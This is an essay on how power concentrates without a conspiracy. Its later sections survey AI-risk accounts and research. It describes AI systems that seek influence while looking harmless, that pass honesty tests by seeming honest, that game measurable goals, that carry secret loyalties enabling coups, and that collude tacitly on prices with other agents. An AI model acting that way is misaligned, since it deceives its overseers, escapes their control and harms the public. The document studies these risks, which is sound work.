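Elected governments often avoid policies that investors dislike, even when the policies are popular. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained this without assuming a conspiracy in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises the argument that many market reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy, so the market represses change without stopping it completely. His example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. An employer who then lays off half her staff is probably thinking about her own accounts, not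 trying to teach ministers a lesson, but ministers still learn from the layoffs.

According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom found some truth but serious exaggeration in the common claim that markets disperse power and politics concentrates it.

The sociologist Fred Block worked out the mechanism in more detail in an essay first published in *Socialist Revolution* in 1977 (Jacobin, *The Ruling Class Doesn't Rule — But It's Got Veto Power*, 2021). In the essay, which Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, he argues that the people who run a state need a reasonably healthy economy, whatever their politics. Without one they lose tax revenue, find it harder to borrow and become unpopular. The economy's health depends largely on private investment. Investors judge whether a country is stable, whether taxes are likely to rise and whether the government will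 interfere with them. Block calls the sum of these judgements "business confidence", and when it falls, investment falls too.

Block then describes what tends to happen when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can reassure them by giving up its programme, or it can press on and impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten domestic firms, which stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses its majority or, in the worst case, the army takes power. Block doesn't deny that businesspeople sometimes conspire, but he thinks conspiracies are "basically superfluous" because separate decisions about profit are enough to paralyse the government.

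Investors can collectively defeat a tax even when none of them is decisive. Suppose 200 firms each account for 0.5% of a country's investment, and a proposed tax leads each of them to cut its planned investment by a tenth. Total investment would fall by 10%, and a finance minister could easily lose her job over that. But if one firm changed its mind, the total would change by only 0.05%.

Most of this alignment has a common cause, since the firms respond to the same tax and all aim to make a profit. The run on the currency also involves tacit coordination, since speculators sell partly because they expect others to sell. Lukes and Haglund count this influence as power, while Dowding calls it systematic luck.

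The evidence is harder to interpret than the argument. Block says his scenario draws on several twentieth-century experiences, including Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist president whom the army overthrew in 1973. But there was a real conspiracy in Chile. In 1975 the US Senate's Church Committee found that the United States had secretly spent about $8 million there between Allende's election and the coup. Chile therefore can't show that conspiracies are unnecessary.

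France under François Mitterrand is a better test. His government took office in 1981, four years after Block's essay appeared, and nationalised banks and large industrial companies. Investors moved money out of the country, the franc was devalued three times, and in 1983 the government turned to austerity. It stayed in office because it took the first of Block's two options. But France had also chosen to tie its currency to its neighbours' and negotiated the devaluations with them, so investors' separate decisions are only part of the explanation.

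Block also describes when he expects the veto to fail. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital, and military production keeps the economy going. In a deep depression, investment is already so low that a threat to cut it further means little. He points out that the state has expanded dramatically in such periods and during post-war reconstruction. The timing supports his argument, although wars and depressions also change what voters want.

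Block treats lobbying and campaign donations as secondary, "the icing on the cake", but they matter more when the investors' veto has failed. After a war or depression, he expects businesses to campaign for a return to the old arrangements. That would be a planned effort to regain a veto that investors may have first gained without a plan.

Whether the veto amounts to concentrated power depends on how many people ultimately control the firms, because thousands of separate investors could share it.

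### Who owns the owners?

In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston looked for this kind of concentration in corporate ownership. They identified 43,060 transnational corporations in 2007 data from a commercial ownership database, then traced the chains of shareholders above them and subsidiaries below them. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and people, linked by about a million ownership ties.

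Vitali and colleagues had to estimate control, because share registers show only ownership. Suppose Ann owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a shipyard. She is entitled to only 26% of the shipyard's profits, but she can outvote everyone else at both companies. Control can therefore be more concentrated than wealth. They tried several rules for converting shares into control, including one that gave full control to anyone with a majority.

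They estimated that 737 shareholders controlled 80% of the combined value of these corporations. A core of 147 companies, which largely owned one another, controlled nearly 40%. About three-quarters of the core were financial companies.

The study doesn't show that the 147 ran the world economy as a group, though news reports treated them that way. The complex-systems scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam objected in *New Scientist* that owning shares in a company does not always mean controlling it, since fund managers hold many of the shares and may not direct the companies they partly own. An index fund, for example, buys shares in every company on a list, and its managers may have no view about how any of those companies should treat its suppliers. The study estimates what shareholders could do with their votes, and few of them use those votes to the full.

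The numbers still matter, because large funds vote at shareholders' meetings. A fund with 8% of a company's votes can decide the outcome when other shareholders are closely divided. Companies may also avoid proposals that they expect their largest shareholders to reject.

The study reveals little about planning, because a network for a single year can't show how the core formed. Firms have many reasons to own shares in one another, including protection against takeovers and sharing risks. Some of these arrangements are explicit agreements between two firms, but they don't require anyone to want a core of 147. A place near the centre wasn't necessarily secure, either. Lehman Brothers was among the fifty shareholders with the most control in 2007, and it went bankrupt in 2008.

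### Do the people at the top plan together?

Researchers can learn more about planning by studying the people who run large institutions than by studying share registers. In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) examined the careers and social origins of the people at the top of the US government, armed forces and large corporations, and divided the history into five periods. In the period after the Civil War, for example, business dominated a weak government. The banker J. P. Morgan's interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 corporations.

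Mills thought the elite of his time took shape during and after the Second World War. Generals needed weapons and corporations wanted to sell them, so a permanent military threat strengthened both. Professional politicians lost influence, partly because American institutions had developed to settle domestic disputes and were poorly prepared for world affairs.

He gave three separate reasons why these people acted together:

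- They had similar backgrounds and mixed socially, so they saw the world in similar ways. This is close to Bourdieu's explanation.
- The institutions they ran had interests that coincided, as with the generals and the arms manufacturers.
- Sometimes they coordinated explicitly.

Mills wrote that the mechanics of the elite were "not often as deliberate" as people taking turns to lead. In *The Structure of Power in American Society* (1958), he also accepted that social arrangements can change without anyone explicitly deciding to change them. He denied that the power elite had come about through a plan, but he thought that many of its members, while pursuing their own interests, found they could do better by working together and did so.

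The encyclopedia entry *Power Elite* notes that critics think Mills may have exaggerated the military's permanent role, and names G. William Domhoff as the best-known scholar to continue Mills's research. Since *Who Rules America?* (1967), Domhoff has traced the foundations, research institutes and discussion groups through which business leaders develop policies and promote them to governments. During the Second World War, for instance, study groups at the Council on Foreign Relations worked on post-war plans with the State Department. In 1972, chief executives of large companies founded the Business Roundtable. Later that decade, it joined a successful campaign against a bill that would have made it easier to form unions.

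Domhoff's evidence counts against treating organised planning as a minor extra. If a fall in investment were enough to stop any unwelcome law, companies would have had little reason to spend so much time and money on stopping this one. It is weaker evidence of how business became powerful in the first place. Chief executives can found a Roundtable because they already run large companies, and a record of their meetings shows how they used that position but not how they got it.

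Robert Dahl argued in a 1958 article that writers like Mills had not shown that a ruling elite existed. To do so, they would have to identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and show that it regularly won. This test separates power from a mere match of interests, like the one that may have helped Britain's farmers.

Dahl applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He used interviews, records and observation to find out who had influenced decisions on party nominations, the rebuilding of the city centre and the public schools. Different people were influential in each field. The mayor was the main exception, and he had to bargain with the others and win elections. If influence is spread this way, an advantage on one issue doesn't automatically bring control over the rest.

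Domhoff re-examined New Haven in *Who Really Rules?* (1978). Using Dahl's interviews and further documents, he argued that the Chamber of Commerce and Yale University had prepared the way for the rebuilding programme before the mayor took it up. This challenges Dahl's account of one of the three fields Dahl studied, but it doesn't show that the same business leaders ran the schools.

A more serious difficulty for Dahl's method is that it covers only issues that come up for decision. Suppose a mayor wants to tax factories to pay for new schools but never proposes the tax because she expects it would make two factories move to the next town. The minutes record no argument or vote, and the factory owners may never hear of the idea. A researcher who counted decisions would miss this kind of influence, which Lindblom and Block describe. Dahl was still right to demand evidence, because anyone can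 claim that a proposal would have existed if people had been less afraid. A draft budget that included the tax would provide that evidence, and so would a comparison with towns whose employers can't easily move.

### What happens once somebody notices

Each of these cases involved some planning. The oligarchs chose whom to shun, kings chose whom to attack, and investors chose where to put their money. But they were planning for smaller things than the concentration of power that resulted, and sometimes the result was the opposite of what they wanted. The Florentine oligarchs, for example, had hoped to keep families like the Medici out of power for good.

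Where the records cover enough time, the people who benefited usually came to understand their position and act on it. In Florence this took about 45 years, from the oligarchs' return in 1382 to the Medici's manipulation of elections in 1427. French kings made emergency taxes permanent. The elite Mills described found that cooperating served their interests, and Block expects businesses to campaign to restore a veto they never had to organise. We can't tell whether this happened in the ownership network, because we have data from only one year.

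Whether a concentration of power is planned can therefore change over time. An investigator in Florence in 1420 would probably have found no Medici plot, but by 1430 the family was coordinating its supporters and choosing its marriages with care. By then the family was also harder to stop, because the new men had nobody else to turn to.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often this happens, since scholars mostly study them because of how they turned out. The Alberti were the pope's bankers before the Medici, and the oligarchs shunned them too, but they never took over the city. Many other families and lords must have had a lucky position for a generation and lost it, and few people write books about them.

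The Medici's hold on Florence does not clearly count as a concentration of power in the sense used here, which requires that other people can no longer change it. The Florentines drove the family out in 1494, sixty years after Cosimo's return, and again in 1527. In 1530 the emperor Charles V and the pope, who was himself a Medici, used an army to force the city to take the family back, and the Medici became hereditary dukes in 1532.

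## Which accounts of AI risk do without a conspiracy?

The Medici gained much of their position in Florence without planning to, and later planned how to use it. Writers on AI risk usually concentrate on either the planned or the unplanned side of gaining power. Some describe people or machines that set out to take power. Others describe companies, governments and households that each adopt AI for sensible reasons, until people have little say over what happens.

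### A coup with fewer plotters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the clearest case of a planned seizure of power. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders. With advanced enough AI, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to her and have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including some that would eventually control military robots. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or break into computers.

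An ordinary coup requires conspirators, but a coup that uses AI systems may not. If those systems are tools, one person could plan and carry out the coup without a human accomplice who might reveal it.

The conditions for a coup could also develop before anyone planned one. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a military buys robot soldiers during tension with a rival power. Officials train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, perhaps only because everyone is in a hurry. A later head of state could then discover that the robots will obey some illegal orders. Leaders have everyday reasons to prefer obedient systems, whether or not they mean to seize power.

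In the other planned story, AI systems take over for themselves. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers systems that make and carry out plans and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. If no single system were strong enough to take control, several would have to cooperate. Bales points out that cooperation depends on whether the systems can reason in the way it requires and whether they find it easier to make deals with one another than with people.

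### When the measure replaces the aim

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), doubted in 2019 that an AI catastrophe would begin with one malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. The first half of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) contains no power-seeking AI at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help to create the society Bob wants.
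2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions get much better at pursuing measurable goals than the aims behind them.
3. The two then come apart. Police software that has to reduce complaints learns to discourage people from complaining.
4. For a while people notice and correct the measures. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections also have to come from AI that pursues something measurable.
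5. Countries that stop using such systems fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's scenario needs only a common cause. A police force in one country and a bank in another lose sight of their aims for the same reason, and neither has to know about the other. It is also hard to say who gains. Shareholders own more and more on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. Christiano accepts that people really would get richer for some time, and that informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

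### Selection for influence

The second half of the essay considers systems that do seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A system that understood its situation and wanted influence would also score well, because it would need a good score to be deployed. Testing for honesty may not help, since the tests also favour systems that are good at seeming honest.

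To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one deployed system in a hundred seeks influence, and each round of retraining and replacement multiplies the ratio of such systems to the rest by 1.1. They become the majority after about 48 rounds. If inspectors catch and remove a tenth of them in every round, the multiplier drops to 0.99 and they slowly die out. So a weak advantage is enough for them to become the majority eventually, but fairly modest checks can stop them. Christiano fears that the checks will get worse, because inspectors need to understand things that the systems do not. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the influence-seekers become the majority after about 104 rounds.

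The systems don't have to agree on anything for this to happen. Early on, each gains influence by being useful and looking harmless. Later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover, and the influence-seekers stop behaving as intended. There may be no fight, and generals could find one day that their orders have no effect. If the systems are all responding to the same shock, their failure still has a common cause. If each waits until it expects the others to do the same, they are coordinating tacitly. In both cases, AI systems as a group end up with the power.

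Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He argued that many goals could lead a system to do so, while few would match what its designers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might give them roughly the right goals before they are capable of sophisticated deception. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

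In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people might be unable to reverse the change. Once they had delegated their work to, say, 100 billion AI workers, those workers together would be much more powerful than humans. Counting the AI workers, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would then oppose going back.

### Companies that trade without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested paying less attention to who does what. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. In his example, a group walks to a restaurant. One person may wander off and catch up, and different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

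His main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that don't buy it lose business. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Eventually they can operate without any other companies. Their goods are so cheap that harm to consumers is hard to prove in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too heavily to shut them down, and the companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

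Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of falling behind. Both versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on those details. If he is right, shutting down one company or aligning one AI system would achieve little, as another would take over its role. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual systems. But he wrote every version, so their similar endings are not evidence that real economies would end up the same way.

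Competition is a common cause of how all the companies behave. They also constantly coordinate explicitly through contracts, but they never agree to exclude people. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations plan quite a lot. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and three of them agree to divide up the Earth. In both versions, a network of automated organisations ends up in control, and no single organisation runs the network.

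Critch connects his idea with the sociological concept of a field, a social space whose structure explains what people do better than their free choices do. That puts him close to Bourdieu, who also wrote about fields.

### An economy, a culture and a state that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most complete account of AI risk that involves no conspiracy. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting or boycotting a company. More importantly, the systems have never been able to function without human work and thought. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in all three, without any coordinated seizure of power.

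Most people have money to spend because they do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would by default stop receiving this money, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Firms would adopt AI because their rivals had. Expectations alone could speed up adoption. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them learn languages well, which gives employers more reason to use AI. Expectations were similarly self-fulfilling for the ten division heads who backed whoever they expected to win.

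In culture, the spread of harmful ideas has always been limited because it depends on living people, and a community whose beliefs ruin it tends to lose out to others. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it was disastrous for the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character. They posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

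States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a repressive law would reduce people's earnings by 5%. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on those earnings would lose 4% of its revenue. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and people's earnings supplied only 5% of revenue, the government would lose 0.25%. Rulers who live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens for money. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that would disappear if machines replaced them.

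Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harm to one another as easily as they can correct one another. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Attempts to protect people can also backfire. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend for it on a state that no longer needed them.

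Competition between firms and between states is again the common cause of most of this. Some of it is tacit coordination, as when people give up on a skill because they expect others to stop paying for it. Some of it is planned. AI companies lobby against some regulation to protect their profits, but like the mill owners of Mulhouse, they are planning for something much smaller than the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power might pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people. In some versions of this outcome, it is hard to say that anyone holds that power.

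### Wealth and advice

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes ways a few people could end up with the power. Some are deliberate power grabs, but others could begin without a plan. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to serve voters and more reason to please the companies. Elections might continue but come too rarely to keep up with events.

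One company or country might also outgrow everyone else. Suppose a company earned 1% of the world's income, more than any company does today, and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would earn half of the world's income after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. The profile lists complications that make this less likely and suggests that it would take a very concerted effort, so this route would still need a plan.

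Biased advice is a better example of an unplanned route. People may come to rely on AI systems to understand events that move too fast for them. The advice might favour the company that built the system because someone arranged it, or only because nobody considered how the training could skew it. In the profile's fictional scenario, a government council takes advice from systems built by a company called Apex AI, and a proposal to block Apex's merger with a rival is quietly dropped. A council member could not tell from the recommendations alone whether anyone at Apex had intended this. If nobody had intended it, Dowding would call it systematic luck, at least until someone at Apex noticed and decided to leave the systems as they were.

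| Account | Why the parties pull the same way | Who ends up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | One plan, with few or no human accomplices | A few people |
| Takeover by misaligned AI systems | Explicit or tacit coordination, unless one system can do it alone | AI systems |
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | Common cause | Nobody in particular |
| Selection for influence (Christiano) | Common cause, perhaps tacit coordination at the end | AI systems as a group |
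| Production web (Critch) | Common cause, plus explicit deals about trade | Automated companies as a group |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Common cause, some tacit coordination | AI systems as a group, or nobody in particular |
| Wealth and biased advice (80,000 Hours) | Common cause, at least to begin with | A few people |

Where no one plans the result, competition or shared training explains why so many decisions favor the same outcome. This makes these accounts more credible than one that relies on interests coinciding by chance, because a common cause keeps operating when circumstances change.

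Whether all of these accounts describe a concentration of power depends on the definition. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. They adapt Weber's definition of power, so someone has to hold the power. The coup meets this definition, and so would the 80,000 Hours routes if they went far enough. Christiano's first story doesn't, although people lose just as much control in it.

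"AI systems as a group" is a harder case. A million copies of one model might count as a single party, like the eleven shareholders whose assistants all ran on one model. Whoever could retrain the copies would then hold the power. If nobody could retrain them anymore, the copies would still act alike, but it would be odd to call them a small group.

### Do people have to lose what AI gains?

AI systems could gain power without people losing it. Bales separates three kinds of loss. AI systems might have illegitimate power over people, which he calls domination, using the word more broadly than Foucault does. People might lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. Or humanity might lose its influence over where civilisation is heading. One of these can happen without the others. For example, people might live well on Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and made nearly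 all the decisions there.

Bales is cautious about the first kind of loss. AI systems would have a reason to control people only if they needed human labour or feared human resistance. Weak systems couldn't control people and very strong ones might not need to, so the danger is limited to a middle range of capability, which may not exist. Even systems in that range might do better to trade with people than to use force, because people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with rival ones. AI systems could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the land and energy people need. Bales thinks this is most likely if the systems have goals so broad that no amount of resources is enough.

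He deliberately leaves out the combined effect of many systems with modest goals, which he compares to a plague of locusts that can strip an area bare. This is the effect that matters most for accounts in which no one plans the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when others stop needing them, a step missing from Bales's argument. Suppose a village has one baker. If she threatens to close on Sundays, her neighbours change their plans, so she has some power over them. Then a machine begins to sell bread at half the price. She can bake as well as ever, and neither the machine nor its owner gives her orders, but her neighbours no longer change their plans when she closes, so she has lost that power without anyone taking it from her.

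This step also weakens one of Bales's reassurances. AI systems will trade or ally with people only if people have something to offer, and people would have less to offer as AI took over their work.

### Would the owners still be in charge?

A serious objection to the production web is that AI systems belong to somebody. If alignment works and an automated company does what its shareholders want, it can be as fast as its rivals, trade with other automated companies and still use its profits as the shareholders wish. Competition alone gives it no reason to harm them. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters, so his story assumes that alignment has partly failed.

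Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because those entrepreneurs were human, the example suggests that today's owners may lose out to other owners, but it is little help in judging whether all of them will lose out to machines.

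Christiano's example of manipulated shareholders is a better reply, though a limited one. Owners judge a company partly by what their advisers tell them, and an adviser whose training rewards satisfied owners may learn to keep them satisfied. But then the advisers, at least, would not be aligned. Another reply is that supervision takes time, so an owner who reviews every decision will fall behind one who doesn't. How much that matters depends on how much time and money it would take for trustworthy AI systems to do the supervising, which nobody yet knows.

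If the objection succeeds, power would go to a few people rather than to AI systems. That mostly reassures people who own a lot of capital. Someone who lives on wages gains nothing from shareholders still controlling the companies that have replaced her.

### Rivals in a narrow market

Competition might also prevent any one party from becoming too strong. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition could put capable AI in many people's hands, and that today's powerful people will resist newcomers.

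The companies that supply computing power for AI are rivals, but there are very few of them. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

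Rivalry probably helps to explain this, and it requires no agreement between companies. Each of the three large companies has a reason to build more data centres because the other two are building them. As the cost of keeping up rises, smaller firms find it easier to rent computing power from one of the three than to build their own data centres.

If three companies split two-thirds of capacity equally, each has a little over 22%, so a customer who dislikes one can threaten to move to another. That limits what each can charge. But competition doesn't restrain them where they want the same thing, such as a low tax on data centres. Like the investors in Block's essay, each could decide separately to build elsewhere, which could give a finance minister a reason to keep the tax low.

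These figures describe markets, though, and don't show how the shares have changed. The companies also rent much of their capacity to others, who choose what to run on it. Legislatures can still regulate or break up all of the companies, so their market share isn't yet a concentration of power in the sense used here.

Kulveit and colleagues point out another drawback of rivalry between countries. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

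### Would it be a catastrophe?

80,000 Hours considers three reasons concentrated power could turn out well. AI might make even powerless people richer than today's billionaires, a ruler certain of staying in power would have less reason to imprison critics, and a developer with no competitors could take more care over safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't find the first two very convincing, because rulers without checks have committed some of the worst atrocities in history. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. In response to the third, 80,000 Hours argues that there are other ways to manage the risks and that the struggle to become the only developer could itself be dangerous.

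That argument is about tyrants, and most of the unplanned accounts don't have one, so they need another explanation of how people come to harm. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 5%. People then have five times as much to spend as before. But if the price of land also rises a hundredfold, they can buy only a twentieth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues call the first result relative disempowerment and the second, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, absolute disempowerment. Which one happens depends largely on whether AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials.

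They regard even the relative kind as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might call it regrettable but not catastrophic. More evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement.

### Where social theory helps and where it doesn't

Social theory best supports the step from many separate decisions to a result that nobody chose. Employers, doctors and legislators in nineteenth-century France each pursued their own aims, and their efforts combined into something larger. The same very likely could happen with companies that adopt AI.

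It also supports the claim that states serve the people they depend on. Block argued that ministers adapt to investors because they need investment. By the same reasoning, they would adapt less to workers they no longer needed. Norway complicates this argument. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so institutions can evidently outlast some loss of dependence. But Norwegians still staff their own state and mostly earn their living by working, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if they did neither.

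Elster would not accept some of the claims about states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states might come to optimise for their own persistence with no regard for people, but this doesn't explain why officials would adopt the practices that help a state persist. Competition could be the mechanism among companies, since there are millions of them and the unprofitable ones close. There are only about two hundred states, and they rarely disappear. A state could probably keep human judges for decades, at some expense, and survive. It might still copy a neighbour that had saved money by replacing its judges, but that mechanism is slower, and voters can interrupt it.

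History gives little support to the claim that people could never regain their influence. Foucault expected resistance wherever there is power, and the Florentines drove the Medici out twice. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every oppressive system so far has still relied on people, which left them some influence and meant the system would collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. A ruler who replaced people with machines would also no longer have to govern people in Foucault's sense, like the manager with fifty software agents. But if every past system has depended on people, history can't show how permanent such a change would be, and the claim rests on a forecast of how completely AI will replace people.

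We also can't learn from social theory whether AI systems will seek influence, or whether systems from different companies will behave alike. Bourdieu could explain why people with similar upbringings act similarly, but researchers can test directly whether similar training has the same effect on AI models.

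## Do separate AI systems act alike or together without agreeing to?

When two language models get the same multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They looked at mistakes because two good models agree on most questions just by being right.

### The same wrong answers

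Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

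One way to compare the two results is to assume that a shared factor leads both models to the same wrong answer in a fraction s of cases, and that they guess independently in the rest. If independent guesses match with probability c, the models agree with probability s + (1 − s)c. On Helm, where the models agree 60% of the time, s is 0.40. On the Hugging Face questions, it is 0.34.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting, and students who have never met choose the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both gave the right answer would also appear to share an error, and this would affect the most accurate models most. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than the models. Comparing models with people would help separate these two sources. Kim and colleagues cite such a comparison by Wenger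 and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble one another much more than different people's do.

Two models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the Hugging Face questions. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The fitted figures imply that when two models from different companies both get a Helm question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation better than average. If that pattern has continued, today's models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other than the models in the study were. The eleven shareholders whose assistants all ran on one model would then gain less independence than they might hope by switching to different brands.

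Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms with the same vacancy ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

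Part of that 20% is harmless, because some applicants don't suit the job and any sensible recruiter would reject them. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants may benefit on average when firms use the same model, because those who get offers have more to choose from. But the simulation does show the effect of a common cause, as in the case of the borrower and her eleven lenders.

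### How prices can stay high without a message

Most experiments on tacit coordination, where parties adjust to what they expect of one another, are about prices. The competitive price in these experiments is the one firms reach when each chooses its most profitable price given the others' current prices. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the firms would choose.

Suppose the two petrol stations whose software sets their prices each earn £1,000 a day if both charge a high price and £600 if both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns £1,500 that day, a gain of £500. But if its rival then charges the low price for good, the station earns £400 a day less from the next day on than if both had kept the high price.

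Whether the cut pays depends on how patient the software is. Let δ be how much it values a pound tomorrow compared with a pound today. The future losses are worth £400 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which is more than £500 if δ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a rival that might not notice the cut. If the rival notices only half the time, δ has to be above 5/7, or about 0.71. The stations can keep prices high as long as both are patient, each can see what the other charges, and each expects the other to respond.

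Software can learn to behave like this. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested Q-learning, a method in which a program records how profitable each price has been in each situation. It tries prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the best. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs reached prices above the competitive level and answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so it was unclear whether real firms would use it.

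Language models can set prices without special training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

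The researchers ran this 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the other set, which repeated that profit mattered. Under the profit-focused set, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own notes mentioned price wars. An agent's price also tended to follow its rival's previous price, which would fit a pattern of rewards and punishments.

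Other experiments gave similar results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a fairly small model was enough to produce tacit collusion, even though the agents began with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level.

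### Is anyone punishing price cuts?

Prices can stay high simply because the agents setting them are bad at competing, so high prices alone don't prove that anyone is keeping them high on purpose. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a simple program called UCB, which favours prices that have earned high profits and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Two copies of it were still charging close to the maximum after ten million rounds, although each learned only from its own profits and didn't use the other's price.

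Two prices moving together is also not enough to show collusion, because a firm that cares only about today's profit will lower its price somewhat when a rival does. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that, in the market Calvano's group used, such a firm would match 29% to 44% of the rival's cut.

Tran and Yu test for punishment more directly:

1. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and the random numbers that will affect its next answers.
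2. In one copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single round. If both agents were charging 1.81, for example, they make one charge 1.63.
3. They compare what the other agent does in the two copies. An agent that drops to 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full.
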